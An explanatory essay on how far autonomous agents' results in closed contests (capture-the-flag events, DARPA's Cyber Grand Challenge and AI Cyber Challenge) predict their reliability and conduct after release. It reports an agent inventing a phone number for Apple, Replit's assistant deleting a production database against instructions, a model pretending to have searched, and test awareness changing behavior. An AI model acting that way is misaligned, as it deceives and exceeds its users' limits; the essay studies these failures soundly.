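# What good behavior in closed competitions shows about autonomous agents released into the open world

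## What a closed competition measures and what release changes

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, without a person approving each step. Some agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and others are trading programs or game-playing systems. Developers and researchers often judge such agents by their results in contests such as hacking exercises, simulated markets, and matches against strong players. They then treat a good result as a reason to use the agent elsewhere, on targets and against opponents that nobody chose beforehand. Whether it is a good reason depends on what the contest measured and how much of the contest's setting remains after release.

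A *closed competition* is a contest, or a test in the format of a contest, in which the organizer fixes the targets, rules, allowed actions and scoring. *Open-world deployment* is the use of an agent where it can meet systems, people and opponents that nobody listed in advance. A closed competition can still allow internet access. In a hacking experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), language models worked from a machine with unrestricted access, but the experimenters had chosen every task and every way to score.

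Much of the evidence on hacking agents comes from *capture the flag* (CTF), an exercise in which the player breaks into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reproduces an easy example called Dynastic. The player receives an encrypted message and the short program that encrypted it. The program shifts each letter along the alphabet by the letter's position in the text, so the player reverses the shifts to read the flag. In harder formats, teams compete against each other. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), each team runs one agent that attacks and one that defends. The attacker's instructions give the addresses of the target machines, the goals in order, and the exact command for submitting a flag.

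Laboratory tests of this kind belong with public contests because they often use the same tasks. The experiment with internet access used forty challenges from four public competitions. A laboratory that reruns such challenges acts as the organizer, but without an audience or rival competitors. The results also tend to agree. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compares observations from live events with results from three laboratory suites. Both suggest that the software around a model, which lets it run tools and try again, has mattered more than the step from one model generation to the next.

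### Capability, reliability and conduct

People may cite a contest result as evidence of an agent's *capability* (what it can do), its *reliability* (how often it does it), or its *conduct* (whether it stays within acceptable bounds while doing it). In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and seeing the app through review. The app went live, with one avoidable human intervention after the agent lost track of some credentials. The agent also gave Apple a phone number it had made up. It was capable of the task, but inventing the number was a failure of conduct, and a single run doesn't show how reliable the agent is.

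Contest scores tend to conflate whether an agent can solve a challenge with how reliably it does so. Suppose an agent solves a given challenge on 80% of its attempts, each independent of the others. In five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of solving the challenge at least once but only a 33% chance of solving it every time. If a contest credits a flag whenever it arrives, the score reflects something near the higher figure, while someone who gives the agent the same job every working day should expect something nearer the lower one.

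Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, running each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under identical conditions, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. In a simulated customer-service job, however, recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each provider complied best, so rising capability does not imply worsening conduct.

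It does not guarantee good conduct either. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They also kept rule violations out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would give a respectable score to an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

### What the organizer holds fixed

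An organizer who closes a competition holds at least six things still, and release loosens all of them.

| | In the competition | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A prepared list of systems that exist for the purpose | Anything the agent can reach, mostly belonging to people who never agreed to take part |
| Allowed actions | Rules and interfaces exclude most harmful moves | Whatever the agent's credentials and connections permit |
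| Opponents | The other entrants, or nobody | Anyone, including people who study this one agent |
| Scoring | A flag, a profit or a win | No score; costs may fall on third parties, and late |
| Duration | A set number of rounds or hours | Open-ended, at far higher volume, while the surroundings change |
| Who gives the orders | The organizer, in one careful set of instructions | Many users, some of them vague, mistaken or malicious |

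The change in targets matters most for conduct. An agent's *scope* is the set of systems it may touch and actions it may take. Human security testers work under a written scope. The glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes constraints that are set before a test starts and give the team authority for defined activities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* for other federal agencies. The template lists sample hostnames and excludes every service not on the list, including connected services. It forbids denial-of-service attacks and phishing, and it requires testers who come upon sensitive data to stop and report it immediately.

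A typical CTF requires almost none of this judgment. The machines an agent can reach are mostly ones it may attack, so a player that ignores scope could score as well as one that respects it. After release, an agent can reach far more systems than it is permitted to attack, and often no technical barrier separates the permitted systems from the rest. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued jointly with the National Security Agency and partners abroad, urges suppliers to permit wide testing on the grounds that arbitrary boundaries do not constrain malicious attackers. Because scope is a matter of permission, an agent shows that it respects scope only where it could have exceeded it.

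Release also changes the instructions an agent receives. Contest instructions are unusually good because someone wrote them once, checked them, and gave them to every entrant. After release, an agent with thousands of users gets the same task worded in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many remained sensitive to rewording of the task. Opponents change too, since an outsider can look for an adversarial policy, a strategy that beats one particular agent regardless of how well the strategy works against others.

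### Validity and distribution shift

Going from a contest score to a decision about release takes several steps of inference, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines separately. *Internal validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test was meant to measure. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Even a test with both kinds of validity can miss harmful behavior on the way to a correct result.

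A competition score can lack internal validity, meaning that it misstates an agent's ability even within the competition. A flag is a string of characters, and an agent may get it by breaking into the target, recalling it from training data, or finding someone's published solution. An ordinary score counts all three as solves. Kirgis and colleagues report cybersecurity agents that found flags in online blogs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines the traces of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges to separate real exploitation from such shortcuts. Scores can also understate ability, because some agents fail when the test setup lacks a tool they need. Kirgis and colleagues note that supplying the missing tool frequently raised performance by more than 10%.

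Even a sound score covers only the tasks in the test, and it can mislead because of *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the test and those the agent meets later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect for chat models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The OpenAI team took the openings of past conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehavior in those replies to forecast the rate after release. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent traffic from OpenAI's own service, and 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

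Their largest error for one model, GPT-5.4, was a factor of 21, and it concerned the model's habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the testing software and the live service, and much less to the choice of conversations. So an agent's behavior can shift because of the software around it, even when its inputs are realistic. These tests also drew on real use, which hacking contests and game tournaments don't attempt to do, so predictions based on such competitions would probably be off by larger factors.

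Contest results also differ from release in which part of the agent's behavior they summarize. A league table reports average performance, and a celebrated win is closer to the best case. For conduct the worst case often matters more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the distinction exact. Each query to a model has some probability of drawing out an unwanted behavior. The worst-query risk is the largest of those probabilities among all the queries in use, while the aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query goes wrong:

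1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues stress that this happens without any distribution shift. Tests use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so scale alone is enough to produce failures that never appeared in testing.

### How much a clean record proves

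How large a failure rate can hide behind a perfect score? Suppose that an agent completes n runs without a failure, and that each run independently fails with probability p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance drops to one in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

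p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains it for surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication, and requires that n exceed 30. The rule gives an upper bound rather than an estimate. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n, or zero, but if it were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than one in twenty.

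An agent that stays within its scope for all 100 rounds of a contest may still have a violation rate of 3%. Tighter bounds require many more trials. *R-BED* (2026) tabulates the results of the exact formula, which puts the upper bound below 10% after 29 clean trials, below 1% after 299, and below 0.1% after 2,995.

A test of 1,000 runs will miss a fault that occurs once in 20,000 runs with probability (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, even if the testers do nothing wrong. If the agent is then released for a million runs, the fault will occur 50 times on average. The testers would need about 60,000 clean runs to lower the upper bound on the fault's rate to one in 20,000. Williams and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the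 chance of seeing that failure at all is about 10%.

### The assumption under the figures

Both calculations assume that the test runs are independent and that they come from the conditions of use. Contests regularly violate the first assumption. Ten attempts at each of ten challenges make 100 runs, but if the outcome depends mostly on the challenge, they carry little more information than ten runs, and the bound for ten clean runs is 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises this objection to published results from several AI developers, some of which count repeated attempts at a single task. On this account, a reported 0% means little unless the developer also gives the number of trials and the rule for choosing them.

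Selection also weakens the evidence a clean record provides. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers a system that developers have already tuned to pass the zero-failure test it then faces. Its clean record is partly a result of that tuning, much as the best of many trading strategies looks profitable partly because it was picked for its past returns.

The requirement that runs come from the conditions of use is harder still to meet, because more runs do not help. Suppose that 2% of an agent's work after release involves situations that never arise in the arena, such as a connected system belonging to somebody else, and that it fails in half of them. Those situations alone produce a failure rate of 1%. A hundred thousand clean rounds would bound the failure rate in the arena below 0.003%, but the 1% would not change. The agent's record in the arena would be the same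 whether it failed in all of the unfamiliar situations or in none. Evidence that the arena resembles the world has to come from comparing the two. Even in situations that look alike to the organizer, test awareness, a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently.

Statisticians can bound the chance of meeting a kind of failure that has not yet appeared, but only for the population they sample from. To check one such bound, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats 4,961 recorded sessions as the whole population and draws 3,000 at random, with replacement, in each of a thousand simulated evaluations. The researchers can check the bound because they have every session in that population and know how often each kind of failure occurs, which nobody does for open-world deployment.

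A count of zero violations also depends on whether anyone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on review methods for drug safety, recommends asking of every report of zero harms how thoroughly the researchers searched for harms, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A CTF scoreboard records only flags, so if no one checks the logs for actions outside the scope, the 100 rounds in "no violations in 100 rounds" don't count as trials, and the 3% bound does not apply.

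### The case for controlled tests

A defender of closed competitions can accept this arithmetic and still hold that they are the best instruments available. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare them to wind tunnels. Engineers compare two wings in the same airflow, on the same mounting, because the comparison would be impossible in the less orderly air of the open sky. Likewise, if two models score 62 and 58 on the same tasks with the same tools, time and budget, the difference can be attributed to the models. If each model ran on the live web in a different week, the difference might be due to the search results.

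Repetition matters as much as fairness. Rabanser and colleagues could measure reliability only because they could run identical tasks five times, reword the instructions and deliberately make tools fail with a probability of 20%. A live market or a company's network does not reset between runs. Kapoor and colleagues, who advocate open-world evaluations, concede that theirs have so few runs that the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents, so they cannot cleanly rank models. Such evaluations are also expensive. The app experiment cost about $1,000, and an experiment in which agents wrote a compiler cost about $20,000. A trial on live systems can also cause the harm it is meant to detect, which is why Williams and colleagues rejected letting an unreleased model act directly on such systems.

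Clean records are also evidence about conduct, though controlled tests of ordinary size can provide much more evidence about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a perfect score should move a reasonable observer who is unsure whether a model produces harmful outputs at a given rate or at half that rate. With 520 independent prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a perfect score shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Testers can do this calculation in advance to find out whether a test could settle a given claim.

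This case is strong, and it seems right for comparing agents or finding frequent faults. It does not extend to external validity, and its better advocates do not claim that it does. Zhu and colleagues describe wind-tunnel results as measurements under the tunnel's conditions, with no guarantee for others. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out a rule for all kinds of test environments, from simulators to security *sandboxes*, which are computing environments meant to be cut off from outside systems. It treats repeatability inside the environment and correspondence with the place of use as separate properties that each need their own evidence, and it holds that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, a thousand flawless repetitions on a practice network support a claim about live networks only as far as someone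 has shown that the two are alike in the respects that matter.

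## DARPA's two contests for automated bug finding

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two contests for programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, used software written for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source code to which the organizers had added flaws. People have since used systems from both contests on ordinary software, so we can compare the contest scores with later results outside the contests.

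### Attack and repair on an artificial operating system

More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) is an account of the contest by the head of ForAllSecure, the company that built the winning machine, Mayhem. An air gap cut the machines off from outside help, so once play began their builders could only watch.

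DARPA commissioned an operating system called DECREE for the contest. An ordinary operating system offers programs hundreds of system calls, which are requests for services such as opening a file or making a network connection. DECREE offered seven, enough for a program to take input, give output, manage its memory, draw random numbers and stop. Programs could not share memory with each other. In other respects they were realistic. They used the instructions of standard 32-bit Intel processors, and programmers could make them as complicated as they liked. Some played chess or simulated particle physics.

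*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the later contest, calls the 2016 setting a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture". Nothing built for the final could run unchanged against ordinary software, because the exploits worked only on DECREE programs and the tools modeled DECREE's seven system calls, not the hundreds in Linux or Windows. This made the event safe to hold, but the results were only indirect evidence about software that people use.

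The final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Most rounds involved 15 programs, which the machines received in compiled form, without source code. A machine that found a flaw could send DARPA's referee an exploit, a patched version of the program, or both. The referee tried each exploit on the versions that rivals were running and tested each patched program for lost features and added overhead. It also passed every team's patches to the other teams, who could search them for flaws or copy them.

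The pseudonymous analyst fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, pieced together the scoring formula from DARPA's documents and the published data. For each program in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program slowed down or lost functions. Security was 2 if no rival could exploit the program and 1 otherwise. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2, rising with the share of rivals whose versions the machine exploited. A perfect machine would get 400 points per program. A machine that patched nothing and attacked nobody would get 200 if no working exploit existed and 100 if one did.

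Under these rules, fuzyll calculated, an entrant that did nothing for all 96 rounds would have scored 258,500 points, more than the 254,452 that earned third place and $750,000. Mayhem won with 270,042, and a machine called Xandra came second with 262,036. Mayhem had been inactive for about the last 30 rounds because data took too long to reach it. The figure for the idle entrant may be too high, since an exploit that failed against patched rivals might have worked on a machine that never patched. Still, the rules gave entrants a reason not to patch, because a flaw lost an entrant points only if a rival exploited it, while every patch put availability at risk. Brumley recalls that a patch with more than 5% overhead could hurt the score more than leaving the flawed program in service. Defenders outside the contest face the same trade-off, but they have no referee to reveal which flaws attackers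 have found.

### Mayhem against human teams, and in military use

DARPA (2016) reported that its program manager, Mike Walker, regarded the final as "clear proof of principle" for automated defense at machine speed. Mayhem then entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention in the same city, and came last of 15 teams. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which organized the tournament, published final scores of 113,555 for the winners and 72,047 for Mayhem, about 2% behind the team in fourteenth place. Mayhem had been ahead of some human teams at many points and, by Brumley's account, on two of the three days.

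The tournament tested Mayhem against tougher opponents but hardly on more ordinary software, because the organizers had adopted the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge so that Mayhem could play. Brumley, who also mentored the winning human team, recalls a line of code that the team suspected but could not exploit. Mayhem exploited it in a fraction of a second by working through the program's possible states. But it could search only for the classes of flaw that its programmers had anticipated, while people could think of new ones.

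An earlier study gives better evidence about ordinary software. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Mayhem began as a research tool, ran it on all 37,391 programs in Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. Brumley reports that they found 13,875 new bugs, of which 250 yielded an exploit that opened a command shell, at $21 per exploit. The underlying methods had therefore worked on real programs before they were adapted for the contest.

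The systems relied mainly on two of these methods. *Fuzzing* runs a program on a huge number of altered inputs and watches for crashes. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would make the program follow a chosen path. Of the bugs Mayhem found in the final, 67% came from fuzzing and 33% from symbolic execution, but the fuzzer often started from a promising part of the code that symbolic execution had reached first.

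The military then bought the technology. CyberScoop reported a two-year, seven-figure contract to apply it to Defense Department systems, including Navy ships and aircraft. ForAllSecure (2020) announced a further contract worth up to $45 million, and C4ISRNET (2020) named users in the Air Force, Navy and Army who had been working with the company on prototypes. The buyer's catalog entry, DIU's *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)*, attributes the purchase to a shortage of automation to support a small expert staff. These contracts show that customers wanted the tool after years of trying it, but they don't measure the flaws it found. By 2020 the company was describing Mayhem as a fuzzing product, which is narrower than the machine that had patched programs and managed its own strategy in the contest.

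### How a cyber reasoning system works

AIxCC moved the task to real code. Its organizers, DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H, asked for a *cyber reasoning system*, a program that takes in a software project and returns proven flaws with repairs. The AI companies that supported the contest gave the teams credits to use language models, which had become available since 2016. In one example from the final, the organizers gave curl, a widely used program for transferring data, new code that copied one field of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking the field's length.

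The system first has to find the flaw. Each project came with *harnesses*, small programs that feed data into one part of the code so that a fuzzer can test it. Most teams combined fuzzing with language models that read the source, marked suspicious places and wrote promising starting inputs. In the curl example, a model might flag the fixed space, or a fuzzer might happen to generate a long field.

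Then the system has to prove the flaw by producing an input that triggers it. For curl, this is a server reply with a field longer than 64 bytes. The project runs with a *sanitizer*, code added to the compiled program that stops it and prints a report when it does something illegal, such as writing past the end of a space in memory. Without such a report, the flaw is unconfirmed. Three teams split this step between two agents, one looking for an input that reached the suspicious code and the other for an input that triggered the flaw.

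Next, a language model reads the sanitizer's report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a patch, which in this case could be a limit on how much curl copies. Four of the seven finalists had a separate component that diagnosed the cause before any model wrote a patch.

Finally, the software tests the patch. In a later experiment on bugs from the contest, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) followed the usual routine of applying each patch, compiling the project, running the project's own tests and replaying the triggering input. If any step failed, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to three attempts in all. Two finalists also fuzzed the patched program, one for five minutes and the other for 25 seconds, to find variants of the input that still crashed it.

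### The final of 2025

Seven of 42 teams advanced from the 2024 semifinal. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the final based on the competition database and every finalist's code, reports that the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, so a single crash could end a team's contest. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credit.

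The organizers scored 48 challenges, which came from 24 open-source projects and contained 63 planted flaws. Systems had to search a whole project in 16 challenges and received a set of recent changes in the other 32, as a developer would when a colleague submits code. A proof of a flaw earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, with fewer points the longer a team took. Systems also earned up to a point for judging each alert from other scanning tools, and could gain or lose up to 7 points for how they grouped proofs, patches and alerts that concerned the same flaw. The weights reflect how much of a developer's time each item would save or waste.

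*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA describes the 43 as 68% of the flaws identified, but they are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. In the semifinal, according to AIxCC's results page, the teams found 22 flaws and patched 15, or 37% and 25% of those planted. The share of planted flaws found therefore rose from 37% to 86%, while the share of found flaws patched rose much less, from 68% to 80%, although the two rounds used different software.

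The totals for the final combine the results of seven systems, and those for the semifinal combine the results of a larger field. Anyone who adopts one of the tools gets only that tool's performance. Trail of Bits (2025), which placed second, reported that its own system found 28 flaws and produced 19 patches.

DARPA reports a cost of about $152 per competition task, which it compares with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it does not define a task. Zhang and colleagues list spending for the seven teams that adds up to about $355,000, or a little under $1,000 per team for each of the 53 projects in the final, including five that did not count for points. Both figures are low compared with the price of a professional audit, but they differ by a factor of about six, which matters for planning a budget.

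### Why the winner won

Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung Research, won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori, which came third, were competitive early but then nearly stopped scoring. The most likely trigger was Wireshark, a large network analysis program that took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse, the last-place system, probably never recovered after its central scheduler ran out of memory. Even Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

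The researchers tried standard techniques on the flaws under laboratory conditions to see how hard the flaws were in themselves. Plain parallel fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general coding agent, patched 33 when given the triggering input. On this evidence, a system that only applied such techniques, but did so reliably throughout, would have placed in the top three.

So the ranking reflects reliability at least as much as capability, and we can't tell from a low score which of the two a team lacked. Members of Team Atlanta co-wrote the paper and the team helped fund the work, so the paper's praise for the winner's engineering deserves a little caution. But the contest's organizers were also co-authors, and the logs of teams that went quiet midway are hard to explain except as failures of reliability.

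The systems also made technical progress. Six of them each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, and language models seem to account for most of that advantage. The models could work out what format an input needed, or how to get past a check that random changes would almost never satisfy. They helped most where the organizers had supplied a set of recent code changes, which narrowed the search. Of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and fuzzing missed, 15 were in such challenges.

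Theori would have taken second place from Trail of Bits if it had not been penalized for wrong submissions. Only 32% of the patches it submitted were correct. The penalty was designed to be mild. A system with 50% accuracy lost 6% of its points on a challenge, and one with 40% accuracy lost 13%.

### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

A patch can stop the crash and pass the project's tests without repairing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues had two security experts review patches that had passed every automatic check in their laboratory runs. Of Claude Code's 53 patches, 20 were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the 57 (46%) from a simpler agent taken from Team Atlanta's system.

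Many of the errors would be hard to notice in use. An agent might respond to an infinite loop by setting an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another patch, to a library for compressed archives, was supposed to block links that point outside the destination folder but also rewrote legitimate links. A third patch included an extra statement that made part of a program's encoding logic unreachable.

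The more accurate of the finalists' systems did better than these two agents, and each used extra checks, such as replaying several triggering inputs or fuzzing the patched program. Three of the seven teams did worse, with at least two-thirds of their submitted patches wrong. In the final, the organizers tested patches against the triggering inputs of all the teams, which exposes a patch that fixes only the case its own team had seen. About 6 of Team Atlanta's 37 patches that counted were wrong (16%), as were about 5 of Trail of Bits' 24 (21%). These rates come from small samples, and both systems had compiled and tested each patch before submitting it. Zhang and colleagues say the contest did not cover the semantic correctness of patches, so a patch that earned full points may still have changed what a program does.

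This is the most important result of the final for anyone who wants to install such patches automatically. An error rate of one in five or six is tolerable if a maintainer reads each patch before accepting it, but not if a system repairs running software unattended.

### Planted and naturally occurring flaws

Contest organizers plant flaws so that they know how many there are. The claim that the systems found 86% depends on a total of 63 planted flaws, corrected from the 70 DARPA first announced. There is no such percentage for the unplanted flaws in the same code because nobody knows how many there were. A new flaw also cannot be in a language model's training data, so the organizers wrote most of the 63 by hand, using historical flaws as inspiration.

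The disadvantage is that handmade flaws can look artificial. curl's lead developer examined those in his project for the blog post *AIxCC curl details* (2025) and found that the organizers had invented whole protocols to hold some of them, including one named "totallyfineprotocl". He thought the flaws were fairly straightforward and expected many current tools to find them. Some flaws in the final carried a "flag" label, as in a capture-the-flag contest, and a system could repair them by deleting the labeled code. Sets of changes that contained a planted flaw were also short, at most about 1,400 lines, while those without one ran from 3,200 lines to over a million.

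A flaw that looks obvious to someone reading the code can be hard to prove. According to Zhang and colleagues, no system triggered two of the six flaws in curl, because the input had to pass through several steps of encryption or encoding. curl's developer suspected that another difficulty was the number of other possible problems the tools would report. A scanning company had recently sent his project more than 600 possible issues. In ordinary work someone has to judge every report, whereas the organizer of a contest with planted flaws knows which reports match them.

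The systems also found naturally occurring flaws in the final, because they were examining real projects. Team Atlanta had already found one in 2024, in the database engine SQLite, and SQLite's developers fixed it (Openwall, 2024). DARPA announced 18 such flaws in August 2025, along with 11 patches. Working later from the competition database, Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund handled disclosure to the projects. In *Hack to the Future*, written for the fund, Woeste reports that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 candidate issues.

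Not all of the 27 qualified as security flaws. Some had disappeared because the project's code had changed, and an existing fuzzing service had already found one. Others were not what the project considers security problems. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any kind of exception when processing a document, so an input that causes an exception is not a vulnerability in that project. In a contest, the organizer decides in advance that a planted flaw counts, so this question never comes up. Woeste concludes that such systems should check their findings against a project's documentation before reporting them.

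### The systems after the contest

DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. By the time the program ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000.

FuzzingBrain, the fourth-place team, has published the most detailed account of its own results. It reported 62 flaws in 26 projects between late 2025 and February 2026. Maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36, including all six in CUPS, which handles printing on many computers, and all three in the data format library Apache Avro. They had fixed none of the five in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux. Unconfirmed reports may still be correct, since some maintainers are slow, and the team puts its false positives below 5%. These are the team's own figures,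 but many of the reports have issue numbers or accepted changes that anyone can look up.

| Count | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 54 | Planted flaws that at least one of seven systems found in the final (DARPA) |
| 18 | Natural flaws from the final, as announced in August 2025 (DARPA) |
| 25 | Distinct natural flaws from the final, in the later study (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 27 | Candidate issues from the final that outside engineers reproduced, not all of them security flaws (Woeste) |
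| 83 | Flaws that the finalists found in DARPA's follow-up program, to March 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| 62 | Flaws that one team reported after the final; 43 confirmed, 36 fixed (FuzzingBrain) |
| 25 | Flaws that Team Atlanta found after the final in 16 projects; 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed (Woeste) |
| 22 | Flaws that the team 42-b3yond-6ug found after the final, 12 of them related to the Linux kernel (Woeste) |

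Adding these numbers together would count some findings more than once, because the counts of 18, 25 and 27 describe overlapping findings from one event, and the 83 may include some of what individual teams report separately. The fixes are the strongest evidence on the question of transfer. In the 36 cases that FuzzingBrain lists and the 9 for Team Atlanta, people with no stake in the contest decided that a flaw was worth repairing. These fixes do not always show that the system's own patch was good, because a maintainer may write a different one.

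The tools needed work before they could do this. Members of several teams told Cybersecurity Dive that they had to modify their systems to look for real flaws, to write reports for people instead of data for a scoring program, and to accept a wider range of inputs. In the contest, for example, the organizers supplied the harnesses and did not score projects that lacked one. FuzzingBrain later used language models to write harnesses for projects that nobody had prepared, and ran each for 20 hours or more. Trail of Bits's contest system read source code, unlike the machines of 2016, which were given only compiled programs. The software in medical devices usually comes in compiled form, so the team built an entirely new system to examine it.

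Cost and a lack of trust also limit use. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists' systems ran on cloud clusters with hundreds of dollars for each challenge, while a small open-source project may want something that runs cheaply on a single machine. Operators of critical infrastructure, DARPA's intended users, have been slow to adopt the technology. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators did not see how the tools would work in their environments, and others could not get permission to try them.

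### From finding bugs to acting on a network

The ability to find bugs carried over to real code. The evidence is stronger for AIxCC than for the Cyber Grand Challenge, probably because AIxCC was closer to real use. Its projects, programming languages and build tools were ones that developers work with, and the flaws were the main artificial part. It is less clear that reliability carried over, because after the final people could restart a system that had crashed or give it a smaller job, and no published count includes the projects on which a system ran and found nothing.

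Neither contest tested how a system behaves toward targets outside its assigned scope. In 2016 the machines were air-gapped and sent their exploits to a referee for testing. In AIxCC a system received source code, built its own copy and submitted files. According to *Direction for Detection* (2024), the semifinal also restricted internet access and allowed outside help only from an approved list of commercial models. For the final the teams managed their own cloud computers, but the task still gave a system no live service to attack and no network to explore. A system proved that a flaw existed by submitting an input for a private copy of the program, which harmed nobody. The absence of incidents is therefore no evidence that such a system would stay within its scope on a company's network, where it could reach machines that belong to someone else.

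The contests did record one behavior that matters to outsiders, which is how many bad reports a system sends. Theori's system submitted about 43 wrong patches and FuzzingBrain's about 46, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. Lacrosse's sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. A computer received all of these submissions in the final, but outside the contest they would have gone to volunteers. Inaccuracy lowered Theori's score by about 7%.

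People prevented that. Ada Logics reproduced the findings from the final, over several rounds of testing, before reporting them to maintainers. FuzzingBrain selects targets that are widely used and exposed to attack, and it requires each crash to pass four checks, one of which rules out crashes caused only by the harness using the software in a way no real program would. These systems' reports were therefore well received because of both the software and the people who decide what it examines and which findings get reported.

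## Hacking agents in the hands of their users

The systems in DARPA's contests examined private copies of software. An agent that combines a language model with ordinary security tools can also log in to remote machines, send requests to live websites and move through a network. What it does to other people's systems depends on who uses it. Since early 2025, contest organizers, security companies and intruders have all used such agents.

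### Results against human teams

The AI company Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions during 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), from Palisade Research, describes two events where Palisade ran a track for AI entrants alongside the human teams. The best agent at both was CAI, from the company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), by CAI's developers, reports results from five events. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), a survey by an active CTF player, continues the record into 2026.

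| Competition | Agent | Final rank | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, March 2025 | Claude | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 | Anthropic |
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | CAI | 20th of 403 | 19 of 20 | Petrov and Volkov |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | CAI | 859th of 8,129 | 20 of 62 | Petrov and Volkov |
| PlaidCTF and DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Claude | No rank given | None | Anthropic |
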